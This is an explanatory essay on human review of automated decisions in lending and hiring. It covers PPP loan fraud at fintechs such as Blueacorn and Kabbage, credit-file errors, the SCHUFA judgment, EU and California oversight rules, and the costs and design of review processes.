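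Even at this speed, some reviewers noticed identity photographs with identical backgrounds, or bank statements whose formatting looked wrong. A former supervisor told the subcommittee's staff that reviewers had reported fraud the automated checks had missed, and that managers had told them to keep pushing applications through. In its written guide, Blueacorn told reviewers to accept a document if they doubted it but were not certain it was fake, and to flag only "extremely obvious fraud", such as an application from Ronald McDonald. It also told them not to compare driving licences with pictures of genuine ones.

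In signal detection terms, the reviewers had some ability to tell forged documents from genuine ones, but their instructions set the threshold for rejecting a document so high that this ability hardly mattered. More training in spotting forgeries would have been wasted because they had orders to let doubtful documents through.

Blueacorn replied that its reviewers could recognise only the crudest forgeries, and that other teams were better equipped to find the rest. Those specialists saw only applications that a reviewer or another source had already flagged, not the fair share that would have made this a reasonable way to divide the work. One of these extra layers of review began on 11 June 2021, after the programme had ended.

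At Blueacorn, some large loans received the least attention, even though mistakes on them cost the most. Stephanie Hockridge, one of the company's founders, complained to the reviewers' supervisor that a $1.9 million application had been waiting for five days, and pointed out how much the company stood to make from it. The fee on a loan of that size was 3%, or $57,000, and Blueacorn's agreements gave it up to 70% of a lender's fees. Representatives of a contractor said that Hockridge had also asked a reviewer to submit large loans from a special "VIPPP" channel without following the normal procedures.

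The lenders that hired fintechs were supposed to supervise them. Several told the subcommittee they had checked only a small random sample of the files. Capital Plus, one of Blueacorn's two lenders, made loans to Blueacorn's founders and said it learned of the loans only months later, although its chief financial officer had signed much of the paperwork.

### What the loan records showed

Internal messages can show how a few companies treated applications, but not how many false ones got through. Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2023), in *Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?*, looked for signs of misreporting across the whole programme. The three economists compared public data on 11.5 million loans with other databases, using four main warning signs. A reviewer with one application on the screen could have found some of these much more easily than others:

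| Warning sign | What a reviewer would have needed |
|---|---|
| The business does not appear in official registers | A search of the register |
| Several businesses at one home address received loans | The other applications from that address |
| Pay per employee is far above the norm for the industry and area | Local pay figures |
| The number of jobs conflicts with what the borrower told another relief programme | That programme's records |

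The last sign worked because borrowers gained by giving the two programmes different answers. Many claimed ten employees in one and only themselves in the PPP.

*Testimony by Professor John M. Griffin* (Griffin, 2022), a statement to a House subcommittee, reports 1.41 million questionable COVID-19 loans, about 12% of all the loans, worth $64.2 billion. Among fintech lenders the share was 23%, according to *Uncovering COVID-19 Loan Fraud Schemes*, an article from the McCombs School of Business at Griffin's university. Fintechs made around 32% of the loans, so the share at other lenders must have been roughly 7%.

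Griffin also told Congress that fintech loans were 6.52 times as likely to be fraudulent. The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis describes what appears to be the same figure more narrowly, as the relative chance that a loan with one of the main warning signs also had a secondary one. The threefold difference is easier to interpret because it compares how often each kind of lender's loans were flagged.

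A flag does not prove fraud, since two freelancers who share a flat could easily have received a loan each. The method also misses many cases, such as a real business that spent its loan on something the programme did not allow. The economists' estimate rises to $117.3 billion when they loosen the criteria slightly and also count loans in excess of the number of known businesses in each county and industry.

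The economists found 938 loans to crop farms in downtown Chicago, each for exactly $20,000, a pattern that is hard to explain innocently. A reviewer might have wondered about one such farm, but finding hundreds with identical loan amounts took a search across many applications.

Suspicious lending by fintechs in 2021 was four times its level at the start of the programme, and the economists flagged 25% of fintech loans in the last month. Lenders could argue that they had to get money to businesses quickly in an emergency, but if haste were the main cause, the problem should have eased after the first few weeks. The larger fee for small loans took effect between the start of the programme and its last month, which fits the idea that lenders were responding to their pay. But fraudsters had also had a year to learn which companies were easy to deceive, so the fee may not explain the whole increase.

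Capital Plus objected that the study counted loans the company had never made. Financial Advisor's *Fintechs Found To Be Much More Likely To OK Suspicious PPP Loans* reports that the company said it had declined more than 20% of the loans that the SBA's website listed as approved or funded. Such an error could greatly change a single lender's rate of suspicious loans. If 25 of every 100 listed loans were suspicious and the lender had declined 20 of those 25, five of the remaining 80 would be suspicious, and the rate would fall from 25% to about 6%. The objection would undermine the wider result only if the same error were concentrated among fintechs in general. The 12 lenders with the most misreporting were all fintechs.

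### Different results under the same rules

In an internal email, the head of policy at Kabbage, another fintech, blamed the SBA's rules for the fraud. The rules did make fraud easier, since they let lenders rely on borrowers' own statements for much of the application. But two established fintechs, Square and Intuit, had some of the lowest rates of suspicious loans in the programme. They had reputations to protect and already knew many of their customers.

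Kabbage handled more than 310,000 PPP loans. Its automated system approved a series of forged tax forms from a fraud ring, and the banks that received the money caught the forgeries. Between April and June 2020, Kabbage cut the teams mainly responsible for fraud reviews from 84 people to 42 and gave work to temporary contractors. In June, one manager told reviewers not to clear an application until they were completely sure of it, but in July another told them they needed a convincing reason to decline. A risk manager said that normal lending standards did not apply because "the risk here is not ours".

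One of the loans it approved went to a nut farm called Deely Nuts, whose address was a holiday cottage on the New Jersey coast. The farm reported no spending on wages or supplies. A reviewer could have spotted both facts in the application within a few minutes.

The Justice Department later alleged that Kabbage had knowingly set weak standards for its fraud checks and discouraged reviewers from asking borrowers for evidence. The claims came partly from two whistleblowers: an accountant who had submitted applications to Kabbage and a former legal analyst in its collections department. By the time Kabbage settled, it had sold most of its business and gone bankrupt. The government received a claim of up to $120 million in the bankruptcy and has since joined a lawsuit against former executives, according to the Justice Department.

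Bluevine, a fintech also overwhelmed by fraud at first, had a more demanding partner in Celtic Bank, which met its staff every day at the start of the programme and then three times a week. The bank tracked fraud separately for each of its fintechs and pressed Bluevine to add new software and more manual checks. Bluevine tested the new controls on fraudulent applications it had already approved and found that they would have caught 78%. Celtic estimated that fraud fell from 8.54% of the money in borrowers' first loans to 0.08% in their second.

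That comparison overstates the improvement. Only people who had already had a first loan could get a second, so Bluevine knew more about them and may already have screened out some fraudsters. Celtic also made the estimate in April 2021, when there had been less time to discover fraud in the newer loans. The 78% is better evidence that the controls worked, though it doesn't measure how many honest applicants they would have stopped.

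Celtic had the same guarantee as other lenders, so it had no more to lose from a bad loan. Its chief executive even wrote that the industry should push the SBA to accept the risk of fraud. The fees gave it no reason to check loans, but regulation did. Celtic probably differed from the lenders behind Blueacorn because it had long experience of federal rules on fraud and money laundering, and a committee that examined the figures.

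A jury convicted Hockridge of conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and a judge sentenced her to ten years in prison for taking part in a scheme to obtain more than $63 million in fraudulent loans, according to the Justice Department's *Co-Founder of Paycheck Protection Program Lender Service Provider Sentenced*. Her husband and co-founder, Nathan Reis, pleaded guilty to the same charge and also received ten years, according to ABC15's *Blueacorn co-founder Nathan Reis sentenced to 10 years in prison*. These cases establish that two of the people in charge of the reviewers were committing fraud themselves, but not how much other fraud a slower review would have stopped.

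### One wrong entry, many lenders

Blueacorn's reviewers could have questioned the documents in front of them, but underwriters who rely on a credit file usually can't question it, because they use it to check everything else.

Suppose a credit file wrongly records that someone stopped repaying a car loan. A lender's model estimates their probability of default at 14%, but with a correct file the estimate would have been 6%. The lender's cut-off is 10%, so it declines them. The next lender buys the same file and makes the same mistake. If an underwriter checks the decision against the file, the model will appear to have been right.

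Like employers that share a hiring vendor, lenders that buy the same credit file may all turn down the same person. If one sympathetic underwriter makes an exception, the applicant gets that loan, but the entry that led to the refusals stays in the file for other lenders to see.

The person who handles the applicant's dispute at the credit bureau can help much more than any underwriter, because a single correction reaches every lender that later buys the file.

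In 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US agency that supervises consumer lending, sued the credit bureau Experian over how it handled consumers' disputes about their credit reports. The agency alleged that Experian often failed to pass on all the evidence consumers had sent, and that it accepted implausible answers from the companies that had supplied the disputed information. It also alleged that wrong entries sometimes reappeared after Experian had removed them. Experian said the suit was without merit.

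If the allegations are right, the review was perfunctory because it relied on asking the company that supplied an entry whether it was correct. That can catch a typing error made later, but if the company's own records are wrong, it will probably confirm its mistake. A bank statement or court document from the consumer may be the only independent evidence, so an investigation that leaves it out has little chance of finding the error. Experian also has limited commercial reason to do more, since lenders pay for credit files and the people described in them mostly do not choose which bureau keeps their records.

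### The Apple Card

Complaints about a score can also be wrong about the cause. In 2019 a software entrepreneur wrote on Twitter that the Apple Card, a credit card issued by Goldman Sachs, had given him a far higher limit than his wife, although they shared their finances. Other couples described similar differences. Many people concluded that the bank's algorithm discriminated against women, and New York's Department of Financial Services opened an inquiry.

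The department examined the bank's policies and its data on applicants in the state, and reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination. Spouses who share their money can have different credit histories. If a couple's cards are in the husband's name and the wife is only an authorised user, lenders may see a long record of borrowing for him and a thin one for her. However, the department criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency. Customers who asked about their limits had found it hard to get a useful explanation, which let the suspicion grow.

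The couples' comparison was weaker evidence than the two applications that exposed iTutorGroup's alleged age limit, because a husband and wife differ in many ways that a lender may legally consider. To find out whether sex made a difference, the department had to compare many women with men who had similar credit records, so a reviewer could not have ruled out sex discrimination by reading one couple's files.

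A reviewer could have told the wife why her limit was low, but would have found it harder to justify raising it under the bank's criteria. Even if she had paid the household's bills for years, the payments counted towards an account in her husband's name. The bank was found not to have broken the law, but that leaves open whether a lender's rule should count those payments in her favour.

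## What makes human review effective, in law and in practice

Several laws treat a decision differently if a person has taken a real part in it. A company that relies on reviewers therefore needs to know whether their work counts, and the rules in Europe and California set different tests:

| Rule | What it requires | Decisions it covers | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | No decision "based solely on automated processing", with three exceptions | Those with legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing credit | May 2018 |
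| Articles 14 and 26 of the EU's AI Act | Systems that people can oversee effectively, and overseers with the "necessary competence, training, and authority" | High-risk uses, including hiring and consumer credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| California's privacy regulations | A reviewer who can interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision | Significant decisions, including hiring and lending | 1 January 2027 |
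| California's SB 947 | A person who corroborates the software's output | Disciplining and dismissing employees | 1 July 2027 |

### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 allows a company to automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person affected, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

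In guidance finalised in 2018, European data protection authorities said that companies cannot avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by having someone give every result token approval. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a private German company that predicts how likely people are to repay loans and supplies the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. Workday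 makes much the same argument in the United States, under different law.

Article 22 applies only to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and significantly affects someone. The Court held that "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a score. SCHUFA's calculation was automated, and it had a significant effect because, according to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused applicants with an insufficient score. Where a score "plays a determining role" in whether someone gets credit, producing it is therefore itself an automated decision.

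The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted, OQ could not demand an explanation of the score from SCHUFA, and the lender could not give her one because lenders generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates it.

After this judgment, a company can't rely on its reviewers' formal powers alone. Suppose two banks buy the same score, and both employ people who can overrule it. One refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score, and the other refuses 70. The score clearly determines the outcome at the first bank. The Court did not say how often staff must overrule a score before it stops playing a determining role, but a record of the second bank's overrides would be the obvious evidence.

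The judgment did not settle whether SCHUFA's scoring was lawful. The law firm Michalsons explains that the case went back to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law provided an exemption. That court had already doubted that it did, because the German statute regulates the use of a score but not its creation. The CJEU added that any national law authorising such scoring must require sound statistical methods, steps to correct inaccuracies and protection against discrimination, in addition to a right to human intervention.

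### Duties that start in 2027

The AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the vendor and the company that uses the system. Article 14 requires the vendor to design a high-risk system so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output and disregard or reverse it. The design must also enable them to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too heavily on that output. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. Article 26 requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

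These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring.

California's privacy regulations come closest to describing what a reviewer should do. A reviewer who knows how to read a score but looks at nothing else would not meet their standard, nor would one who studies the whole file but needs a manager's permission to depart from the score. Companies have a reason to meet the standard, because a process that includes human involvement as the regulations define it is exempt from their requirements for automated decisions, such as giving people advance notice.

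Governor Gavin Newsom cited these regulations in October 2025 when he vetoed a bill on automated decisions at work, calling it "overly broad" (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). On 30 September 2026 he signed a narrower version, SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act". It bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on one primarily, a person must corroborate the output, and the employer must tell the employee that this has happened. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, the employer can't use it for the decision.

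National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) notes that the vetoed bill would have covered hiring, which SB 947 does not. SB 947 therefore does nothing for rejected job applicants. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026) reports that the state's labor commissioner, its attorney general and local prosecutors can enforce the law. TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) also gives the start date as 1 July 2027, but National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives 1 January. The January date is probably a mistake, because the layoff-notice law covered in the same article takes effect then.

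### What the law can't easily enforce

The AI Act's duty to make people aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on software, falls on the vendor, who controls the screen and the instructions. But people are also prone to this bias when they are tired, overworked or not accountable for the result, and the employer or lender controls those conditions. Article 26 does not mention the bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier argue that it should oblige the company using the system to act on the causes it controls.

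They also expect some vendors to treat the duty as just a notice requirement, for example by adding a line to the screen telling recruiters not to rely too heavily on the score. There is little reason to think this would work. In the European Commission's experiment, a warning that relying on the model could lead to discrimination seems to have made little difference.

Violations are also hard to prove. One bad decision rarely shows that a reviewer relied too heavily on the software, and repeating the work as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts will have to depend on experts who examine the working conditions, including the time stamps on decisions. If a recruiter rejected 300 applicants in 50 minutes, an average of one every ten seconds, an expert can conclude from the log that the recruiter did not read the applications, even without knowing which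 rejections were wrong.

A vendor that worries only about over-reliance could design its software to encourage overrides. The employer and the applicants would bear the consequences of wrong overrides. When the software rarely makes errors, a reviewer who intervenes too readily can introduce more mistakes than the software made.

Complying with the AI Act would not necessarily satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR. A bank could buy well-designed software, train its staff and warn them about automation bias, but still let the software's score determine nearly every decision. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that these could be automated decisions under the SCHUFA judgment.

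They also criticize an exemption in the AI Act for certain systems that are not meant to replace or influence, without proper human review, an assessment a person has already made. Vendors decide for themselves whether they qualify, and people can rely heavily on software that is only supposed to support them. The loophole is smaller for hiring and credit because the Act excludes systems that profile people from the exemption, so a vendor whose software scores applicants should rarely be able to use it.

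### Six conditions for effective review

The cases in hiring and lending suggest six conditions for effective review: the reviewer needs authority to change the outcome, independent information, time, skill, and pay that does not depend on volume, and the company needs a record of altered inputs and overrides. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar list from research in psychology, computing and law. In its framework, overseers must have the right information, notice the relevant parts, interpret them correctly, and have a feasible way to act at the time. The framework organises existing knowledge and includes no new experiments. The evidence is much stronger for some of the six conditions than for others.

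Reviewers can't correct an outcome without the authority to change it, but experiments and workplace data show that authority alone is not enough. The ETH students made predictions less accurate when they could adjust them, and the managers who most often overruled a hiring test had the worst results.

Letting reviewers change decisions in only one direction may help, because it limits the damage a poor reviewer can do. Berg's risk managers could refuse a loan that the software would have allowed, but could not approve one it had rejected. A reviewer under SB 947 can similarly stop a dismissal. This kind of authority protected the bank in lending and protects the employee in a dismissal. The equivalent for job applicants would be a reviewer who can advance people the software rejected but can't reject those it passed. None of the hiring studies described so far tested that.

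Reviewers need information beyond the data the software used, because otherwise they will usually find that the software was right. The second National Law Review article gives the example of software that reads timecards and identifies an employee as chronically absent. The timecards will confirm the absences, but the employee's file may show that they were on protected leave.

SB 947 does not clearly require the reviewer to open that file. TechRadar says reviewers must provide their own evidence, but the National Law Review says they may rely on either the data behind the output or other evidence, such as a witness interview. If the original data are enough, an employer could corroborate a mistake with the same data that caused it.

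The case for independent information rests mainly on this reasoning and on examples such as the false Paycheck Protection Program applications that a search of a business register would have exposed. An explanation of the score appears to be a poor substitute. Gaube and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment on personnel selection in which explanations did not reduce the harm done by incorrect AI advice. From an explanation, a recruiter can learn that the software marked an applicant down for a gap in employment, but not why the gap is there.

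Reviewers need a minimum amount of time, since nobody can read a CV in two seconds. Beyond that, the evidence comes from cases such as Blueacorn, whose reviewers had under 30 seconds per application but also had instructions to let doubtful documents through. None of the hiring or lending studies described so far gave some reviewers more time than others while keeping everything else the same, so it is unclear how much a company would gain by moving from two minutes to five. Extra time probably helps most when reviewers can use it to get new information, for example by phoning an employer.

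Specialist knowledge helps a reviewer test a programmer's claims or recognise an implausible income. But when the European Commission tested human resources and banking professionals, a biased model still influenced them. Gaube and colleagues warn that using AI can erode the skills needed to oversee it, citing an observational study of doctors who perform colonoscopies. A recruiter who has read only the software's shortlists for years may be out of practice at judging unsorted applications. A company could counter this by having recruiters assess some applications before they see the software's score.

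The best evidence supports not tying reviewers' pay to volume. It comes from the New England bank's comparison of loan officers paid by volume with those on salary, and from Berg's study of salaried risk managers, whose results may partly reflect the value of having a second person look at the file. Nobody has run a similar test on the pay of people who review hiring decisions.

None of the four rules in the table mentions how a company pays its reviewers or what targets it sets for them. A regulator that asks for training records could also ask for those targets, and would probably learn more from them.

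**Records.** The case of the European bank that stored every attempt at a rating shows that good records can reveal a lot, but only if someone reads them. The evidence is observational. Economists used stored data to detect altered inputs and bad overrides, but no experiment has shown that keeping such data improves decisions.

A useful record would include every version of the inputs, who changed them and when, the score the reviewer saw, the reviewer's decision and reason, and how the worker or borrower later performed. A log that starts when a loan officer submits the final figures would not show whether the officer had manipulated them earlier. Without the later outcome, the company would know how often its staff disagree with the software but not which of them is right.

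### The cost of reading 100,000 applications

Suppose an employer receives 100,000 applications a year, and a recruiter can read a CV and compare it with the job requirements in five minutes. Reviewing every application would take about 8,300 hours, enough work for five full-time employees. The review would cost about £208,000 at £25 an hour.

At ten seconds each, the same 100,000 applications take about 280 hours to review and cost about £7,000. One person could finish them in seven weeks, but would only have time to look at each score and click. In both cases the employer could truthfully say that a person had looked at every application, and the faster review saves it about £200,000 a year.

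Suppose also that 3,000 of the software's decisions are wrong and that the slower reviewers correct 60% of them. Each of the 1,800 corrections costs about £116, before counting any correct decisions that the reviewers wrongly change. That is little compared with what a chance at a job is worth to someone who would otherwise have lost it, but it may be a poor investment for an employer that already has plenty of good candidates and gains little from finding another. Lenders have a stronger reason to pay for catching bad loans than for finding good borrowers they wrongly refused, because only the bad loans show up in their accounts.

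### Everything, flagged cases or a random sample

Most companies will not pay for five minutes on every application, so they have to choose which ones to review. In this example, suppose that the software flags the 10,000 applications closest to the cut-off, and that these contain half of its 3,000 errors:

| What people review | Applications | Hours at five minutes each | Wrong decisions they see |
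|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100,000 | 8,333 | 3,000 |
| Flagged cases | 10,000 | 833 | 1,500 |
| A random sample | 2,000 | 167 | About 60 |
| Flagged cases and a random sample of the rest | 11,000 | 917 | About 1,517 |

Reviewing every file gives each applicant a chance of being noticed, but only three in 100 files contain an error. Gaube and colleagues point out that people are bad at staying alert during long periods when little goes wrong. Even an attentive reviewer would miss adverse impact, a wrong objective and information that is true but no longer informative, because none of these is visible in a single file.

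Flagging scores close to the cut-off raises the share of reviewed files with an error to 15 in 100, but it misses errors far from the cut-off, such as those that a false entry in a credit file can cause. It also misses applicants who successfully game the score. If a lender reviews everyone who scores between 580 and 620, an applicant who knows this will aim for 621.

A random sample corrects very few individual decisions, and it can easily miss something rare. If 20 of the 100,000 applications contained a forged payslip, a sample of 2,000 would miss all of them about two times in three. But the sample shows roughly how often the software is wrong, provided the reviewers can recognise its mistakes.

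The combination in the last row takes only 84 hours more than reviewing flagged cases alone. The reviewers check 1,000 random applications from the 90,000 without a flag and find about 17 errors. This implies roughly 1,500 errors among all the unflagged applications, though with a sample this small the true number could plausibly be between 800 and 2,200. The company then knows that its flags miss a large share of the errors, which it could not have learned from the flagged cases.

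A company can also try to design better flags. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) proposes a method that scores each applicant twice, once as they are and once with characteristics such as sex, race and age changed to those of an advantaged group. An applicant counts as harmed if the change turns a rejection into an acceptance. Reviewers start with the applicants whose scores changed most.

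Barach tested this on US census records, using a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000 and treating a high prediction as a successful application. Reviewing the top 5% of the list found 55% of the people harmed, compared with 6% for a random selection of the same size. Reviewers needed to look at 1% of the decisions to find half of the people harmed, 34% to find 80%, and 54% to find 90%. With 100,000 applications and five minutes per review, finding half would take 83 hours, finding 80% would take about 2,800 hours, and finding 90% would take 4,500 hours.

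The comparison with random review is biased towards the method, because the same calculation determines both who counts as harmed and who goes to the top of the review list. Barach also trained the model being audited and gave it sex, race and age as inputs. Many commercial models, including those from pymetrics, don't use these inputs. An auditor would first have to identify the inputs that act as proxies for them, and the method would miss any proxy the auditor overlooked.

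Barach warns that a threshold that flags too many decisions will overwhelm reviewers and lead them to second-guess sound ones, while one that flags too few will miss harm. If the employer in the example quadrupled its flags to 40,000 without hiring more reviewers, the time for each would fall from five minutes to 75 seconds. The remedy is to set the threshold using a sample of local cases for which people have already worked out the right answer.

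A badly designed flag can be worse than none. An earlier version of Barach's method flagged people according to how much of their score came from protected characteristics. Given one decision that those characteristics had changed and one that they had not, it ranked the changed decision higher only 26.5% of the time, compared with 50% for random ranking. The measure ignored the cut-off for passing, so it could flag someone far below the cut-off because much of their score came from their age, even though they would have failed at any age.

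### Who looks after the objective

Barach also calculated what would happen if the company reversed every flagged decision. Women's pass rate would rise from 8% of men's to 45%, still far below the four-fifths threshold. Much of the remaining gap came from details that the model was supposed to use, such as education and working hours, which differed between men and women. Reviewers could agree with every flag and still leave that gap in place, so somebody has to decide whether those details belong in the score.

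Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into three layers. People in the real-time layer examine individual outputs. Those in the systemic layer watch how the system behaves over many cases and can change it, and those in the compliance layer enforce legal and contractual duties. The systemic and compliance layers are both forms of system-level oversight.

Their hiring example concerns software that transcribes recorded video interviews and rates each applicant's fit from 0 to 100, after training on 1,000 earlier applicants. Bad audio leads to mistakes in the transcript, especially for people whose first language is not English, and this can lower their rating. The three layers handle the fault differently:

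- A hiring manager gets a warning if the audio or transcript of an interview looks unreliable, and can ignore the rating and assess the applicant directly.
- A technician monitors how ratings differ between groups over time, and can stop the software.
- Compliance officers judge whether a reported problem is a matter of fairness, and can also stop the software.

For this fault, it is sensible to divide the work between the manager and the technician. The manager can help an applicant who has a bad microphone but would not discover that non-native speakers get lower ratings in general. The technician can discover that pattern but would not usually listen to individual interviews.

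The hiring example is less convincing in other respects. The hiring manager uses the ratings, oversees them, and is responsible for completing the task quickly, which creates the same conflict of incentives that damaged review elsewhere. When Gaube and colleagues filled in their own template, they also found that two people formally in charge of oversight may each leave a problem to the other.

Nobody in the example is assigned to check the objective, either. The example lists how well the people hired later perform as one of the outcomes that matter, but the manager monitors transcripts, the technician monitors ratings and the compliance officers monitor fairness. If the software had learned to reward confident speakers for a job that needs careful ones, they could all do their work well without noticing.

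The company that uses the system has to give this responsibility to a named person. A vendor can't take it on, because it doesn't know how the employer's recruits perform unless the employer tells it. Recruiters see individual applicants and can't retrain the model. A compliance officer checks whether the system is lawful, not whether it chooses good workers. The person responsible should be a manager who answers for the quality, not the number, of hires or loans, and who can move the cut-off, change what the model predicts or switch the system off.

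Suppose a manager looks at 200 people a year after the company hired them using an automated screening score. Of the 100 with the higher scores, 62 are doing well, and of the 100 with the lower scores, 60 are. Among the people hired, the score was almost useless for predicting performance. It may still have screened out some very weak applicants, which the manager could test by hiring a few people at random from those who would otherwise be rejected for low scores. Reviewing individual cases would not have revealed either how well the score predicted performance among those hired or whether it screened out weak applicants.

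The owner also has to decide in advance how to handle differences between groups. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a vendor that says its software will select every group at a rate at least 80% of the highest group's. An employer has ten male and ten female applicants, and the software picks four men and three women. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, below the vendor's standard, but one more woman would have made the rates equal. With so few people, the ratio is weak evidence of whether the software is fair. The vendor's standard also doesn't determine whether the selection is legal, because the employer must follow EU discrimination law, which has relied less on fixed statistical thresholds. If the company has not said who judges such results, the recruiter on duty will have to judge them.

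An owner inside the company will normally want what the company wants. This helps when the software predicts the wrong thing by accident, since a bank does not want to lend to people who will default, but it does not help applicants when the company is content with the result, as iTutorGroup allegedly was with its age limit. Green's proposal for a public justification addresses this problem in government by involving an elected body. A private employer or lender would have to give the software's rules and the pass rates for each job to a regulator or an independent auditor.
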